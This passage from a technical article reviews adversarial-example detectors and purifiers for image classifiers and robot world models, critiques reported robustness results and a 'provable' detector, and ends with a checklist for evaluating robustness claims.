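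At a 5% false-positive rate, a Mahalanobis detector using ResNet-18 features flagged all of these heavily altered images when the attacker ignored the detector, as well as 98% of ordinary PGD attacks. When the attacker took the detector into account, it flagged none of the heavily altered images. The changes were as large as before, and the classifier kept the original label at least 99% of the time.

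A second detector fitted to separate data also flagged none of the images, so the attacker didn't need the defender's exact detector. Borji got the same result with one covariance matrix for all classes and with one per class, using features from either of two layers. A nearest-neighbour detector that compares the angles between features never flagged the images, even when the attacker made no attempt to evade it.

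These results show that a distance measured in feature space may miss large changes to the pixels. A change of length 12 is about 28 times as long as the camera noise in the earlier example, yet the altered images had features that looked normal. A detector that measured distances between pixels might still have detected the change. The experiment doesn't show how easily a small change that alters the label would evade the detector. Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply to the experiment, because the label stays correct.

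### Purification under stronger attacks

A purifier doesn't need a threshold, but like a detector, it may fail when an attack targets it and the classifier together. Several purifiers looked robust mainly because the attacks in their original tests handled the purification step badly. The table gives the percentage of attacked CIFAR-10 images that the classifier labelled correctly after purification.

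| Purifier | Weaker test | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.4 | 46.8 |
| GDMP | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| DISCO | 47.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIPure, similarity version | 91.1 | 0.0 |
| CLIPure, diffusion version | 88.0 | 0.0 |
| TARO | 88.3 | 71.1 |
| TARO with a model of attacks | 86.9 | 87.5 |

The first three rows come from Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), and the rest from Wesego and Rooshenas. DiffPure and GDMP use diffusion models, while DISCO repairs images with another kind of network. CLIPure gradually adjusts its representation of an image before classifying it. Its original evaluation computed the gradients through those adjustments incompletely, so the attacker couldn't work out how a change to the image would affect the purified result.

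TARO also adjusts an image step by step. At each step, it denoises the image at a high noise level, which gives a coarse version c, and at a lower level, which gives a finer version f. It then moves the image towards

c + γ(f − c).

With γ = 1, the target is the finer version. TARO worked best against the main attack when γ was 1.5, which places the target beyond the finer version and exaggerates the detail that the coarse version lacks. The version in the last row also uses a network trained on examples of attacks, so it uses information beyond what normal images look like.

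In May 2026, Wesego and Rooshenas also reported tests with DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth changes across an image. Accuracy fell to 0% for two standard forms of diffusion purification, but was 90.1% for TARO with its model of attacks. Smooth changes resemble natural variation, which a denoiser preserves.

The 0% isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that DiffBreak limits how different an image looks according to a perceptual measure, but doesn't limit the change to each pixel. TARO's 90.1% comes from only 64 images in each of three trials. For 64 images, sampling error alone is about 7 percentage points either way. The stronger test in the table used 128 images, so the drop from 88.3% to 71.1% is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

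### Randomness or projection

Diffusion purifiers add random noise, so the same image can give a different result each time. An attack tuned to one result may fail on the next, which can make a purifier look robust for reasons unrelated to the manifold. Lee and Kim found that DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy against AutoAttack, but only 46.8% against a simpler attack that averaged over the purifier's randomness.

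A true projection onto the manifold would protect the classifier without randomness, because the attacker would have to find an error on the manifold. Shamir and colleagues' tangent-only attacks on CIFAR-10 needed changes about six times as long as unrestricted ones, so projection could substantially hinder an attacker. An evaluator can separate the effect of projection from that of randomness by fixing the random noise and revealing it to the attacker. If accuracy then collapses, the protection came from the randomness.

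Testing a randomized purifier only once per image also overstates its protection. If an attacked image gets past the purifier 30% of the time, a single trial per image gives an accuracy of 70%. But an attacker who can submit the image ten times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

Keeping the purifier secret may not help either. Wang and colleagues built attacks using one diffusion purifier and tried them on eight others, including simple filters and image compression. With changes of at most 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. The classifier was the same throughout, so the result applies to a defender who hides only the purifier. The Mahalanobis detectors that Borji fitted to separate data also shared weaknesses, although Wang and colleagues don't expect detectors to share them as purifiers do.

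### When evading the detector reduces the harm

An attacker who has to stay near the manifold may lose the ability to do damage. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (Chen, Ji and Guo, 2026) reports such a case for robots that use a world model. The world model predicts a short sequence of future images, in compressed form, from a camera image, and a planner or safety check may rely on this prediction. The attacker changes the camera image slightly to corrupt the prediction.

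The detector adds a little noise to the prediction, runs the world model's own denoiser on it, and measures the size of the denoiser's correction. Chen and colleagues then let the attacker balance corrupting the prediction against avoiding detection. In the table, corruption is one minus the cosine similarity between the attacked and clean predictions, so zero means they point in the same direction. Clean predictions had an average detector score of 0.369.

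| Weight on avoiding detection | AUROC | Average detector score | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.562 | 0.279 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.407 | 0.241 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.345 | 0.156 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.337 | 0.064 |

The table doesn't fully support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker can evade the detector only by giving up the corruption. In the third row, attacked predictions already looked more normal than clean ones, but more than half of the corruption remained. That remaining corruption, 0.156, is above 0.1, the limit for a trustworthy prediction under the stricter of two tolerances used elsewhere in the paper.

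An AUROC of 0.06 also overstates the attacker's success. It means attacked predictions had unusually low scores, so a detector that flagged scores at both extremes could catch most of them. The attacker would then aim for the normal average score of 0.369, which falls between the second and third rows, where corruption is between 0.156 and 0.241.

The experiment covered four simulated tasks and measured changes in the prediction, not whether the robot failed. How much an attack harmed a robot depended on how the robot used its predictions. In a different system, whose planner relied on its predictions, an attack cut the success rate on one task from 55% to 5%, but a robot that kept correcting itself from new camera images was barely affected.

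A simple inequality shows when evasion should reduce harm. Let f be a number that a system computes from its input, x the original input, x′ the attacked one, and P(x′) the projection of x′ onto the manifold M. Then

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ K · dist(x′, M) + |f(P(x′)) − f(x)|,

where K is the largest factor by which f can multiply distances. Evading an accurate distance score makes dist(x′, M) small. This limits the harm only if K is modest and the attacker can't do much damage by moving along the manifold.

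Image classifiers usually fail the first condition, because a change of length 0.30 can switch the label. The world-model detector is better placed because it measures the prediction itself, and the harm comes from corrupting that prediction. Small departures from the manifold therefore do little damage by themselves, and the attacker would have to replace the prediction with a different but equally natural one. When Chen and colleagues tried to steer predictions towards another scene, they closed only 21% of the distance, and the decoded images still showed the original scene. A stronger attack might do better, and the detector would have no basis for flagging a natural prediction of the wrong future.

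### What a "provable" detector proves

In October 2026, Kaul and colleagues described a detector with what they call the first guarantees of when detection must succeed. It compares an image's neighbours in an ordinary feature space with its neighbours in a space of rounded images. To round an image, the detector scales each pixel value to a whole number and moves it up or down to a neighbouring prime, with a secret key deciding which. A small attack should move the image's features a long way but hardly change the rounded version, so the two sets of neighbours should stop matching.

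The Gromov–Wasserstein distance measures the mismatch. It compares two sets of points using only the distances within each set, so the sets can lie in different spaces. The main theorem states that the mismatches for a clean image and an attacked one differ by at least

max(L_adv − U_clean, L_clean − U_adv, 0),

where each L is a lower bound on a mismatch and each U is an upper bound. If the bounds for clean and attacked images overlap, both differences are negative and the guaranteed gap is zero. The theorem then says nothing, since any two numbers differ by at least zero.

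This matters because the bounds are loose. With the detector's eight neighbours, the first difference is positive only if an attacked image's neighbours split into a near group and a far group with a wide gap between them. The gap minus the neighbourhood's width in the rounded space must exceed 2.6 times the combined limits on the radii of the clean neighbourhoods.

Kaul and colleagues argue that the gap grows with the size of the attack. But their key assumption is only that the average squared movement of the features is at most Dσ²ε², where ε is the largest change to any pixel and σ is a constant. An attack that barely moves the features also satisfies this upper limit, so a guarantee of detection needs a lower limit. In the proof, they treat the upper limit as if every attack reached it. The feature movement has a minus sign in the paper's full expression for the lower bound for attacked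 images, so the bound shrinks as the attack grows.

The proof also assumes that an attack doesn't change the image's set of nearest neighbours, at least in the rounded space. But in feature space, the detector is supposed to work because an attack moves the image towards the neighbours of another class. The guarantee applies to a threshold on one mismatch, whereas the detector in the experiments feeds six measurements to a classifier trained on clean and attacked images. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees depend on explicit assumptions and describe only local geometry.

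The experimental results are better than the proof. The detector was 97.8% accurate against ordinary PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, and 84% to 90% accurate on three data sets against attacks designed to evade it. In the evasion tests, the attacker knew the detector's design but not its secret key, so the tests don't show how much of the protection comes from the geometry and how much from the key. A secret key is a legitimate defence if the operator can replace it and attackers can't work it out, but it doesn't support the broader claim that attacks are inevitably detectable.

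The paper's precision and recall for PGD imply a false-positive rate of about 3%, if the test used equal numbers of clean and attacked images. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 30,000 inputs in a stream of a million mostly normal ones.

### A checklist for robustness claims

1. What did the attacker know? The attacker should know the classifier, the detector or purifier, and the threshold. If the defence relies on a secret, the evaluators should name it and also report results with the secret revealed. A test on attacks built against the classifier alone measures something else.

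2. How much could the attacker change? A result needs a stated limit and a stated measure of distance, because a defence can hold against changes of 8/255 per pixel and fail against smooth changes that are larger but equally hard to see. For a detector, halve the limit and ask whether the classifier that Tramèr's theorem implies is believable.

3. What was the false-positive rate? The evaluators should set the threshold on held-out normal data before the attack and report the detection rate at that threshold, not only the AUROC. They should count an attack as successful only if the input both passes the detector and does the harm in question.

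4. How many times did they repeat random steps? If the defence uses randomness, the attack should take this into account, and the evaluators should report how often an image succeeds at least once in several attempts. They should also give the number of images. If none of 64 attacked images succeeds, the true success rate could still be nearly 5%.

5. Does the attack itself work? It should succeed almost every time with the defence switched off, and also with the defence on once the limit on changes is very large. Giving it more steps or more knowledge shouldn't make it less successful. If any of these checks fails, a high robust accuracy may only mean that the attack is broken, as it was in CLIPure's original test.
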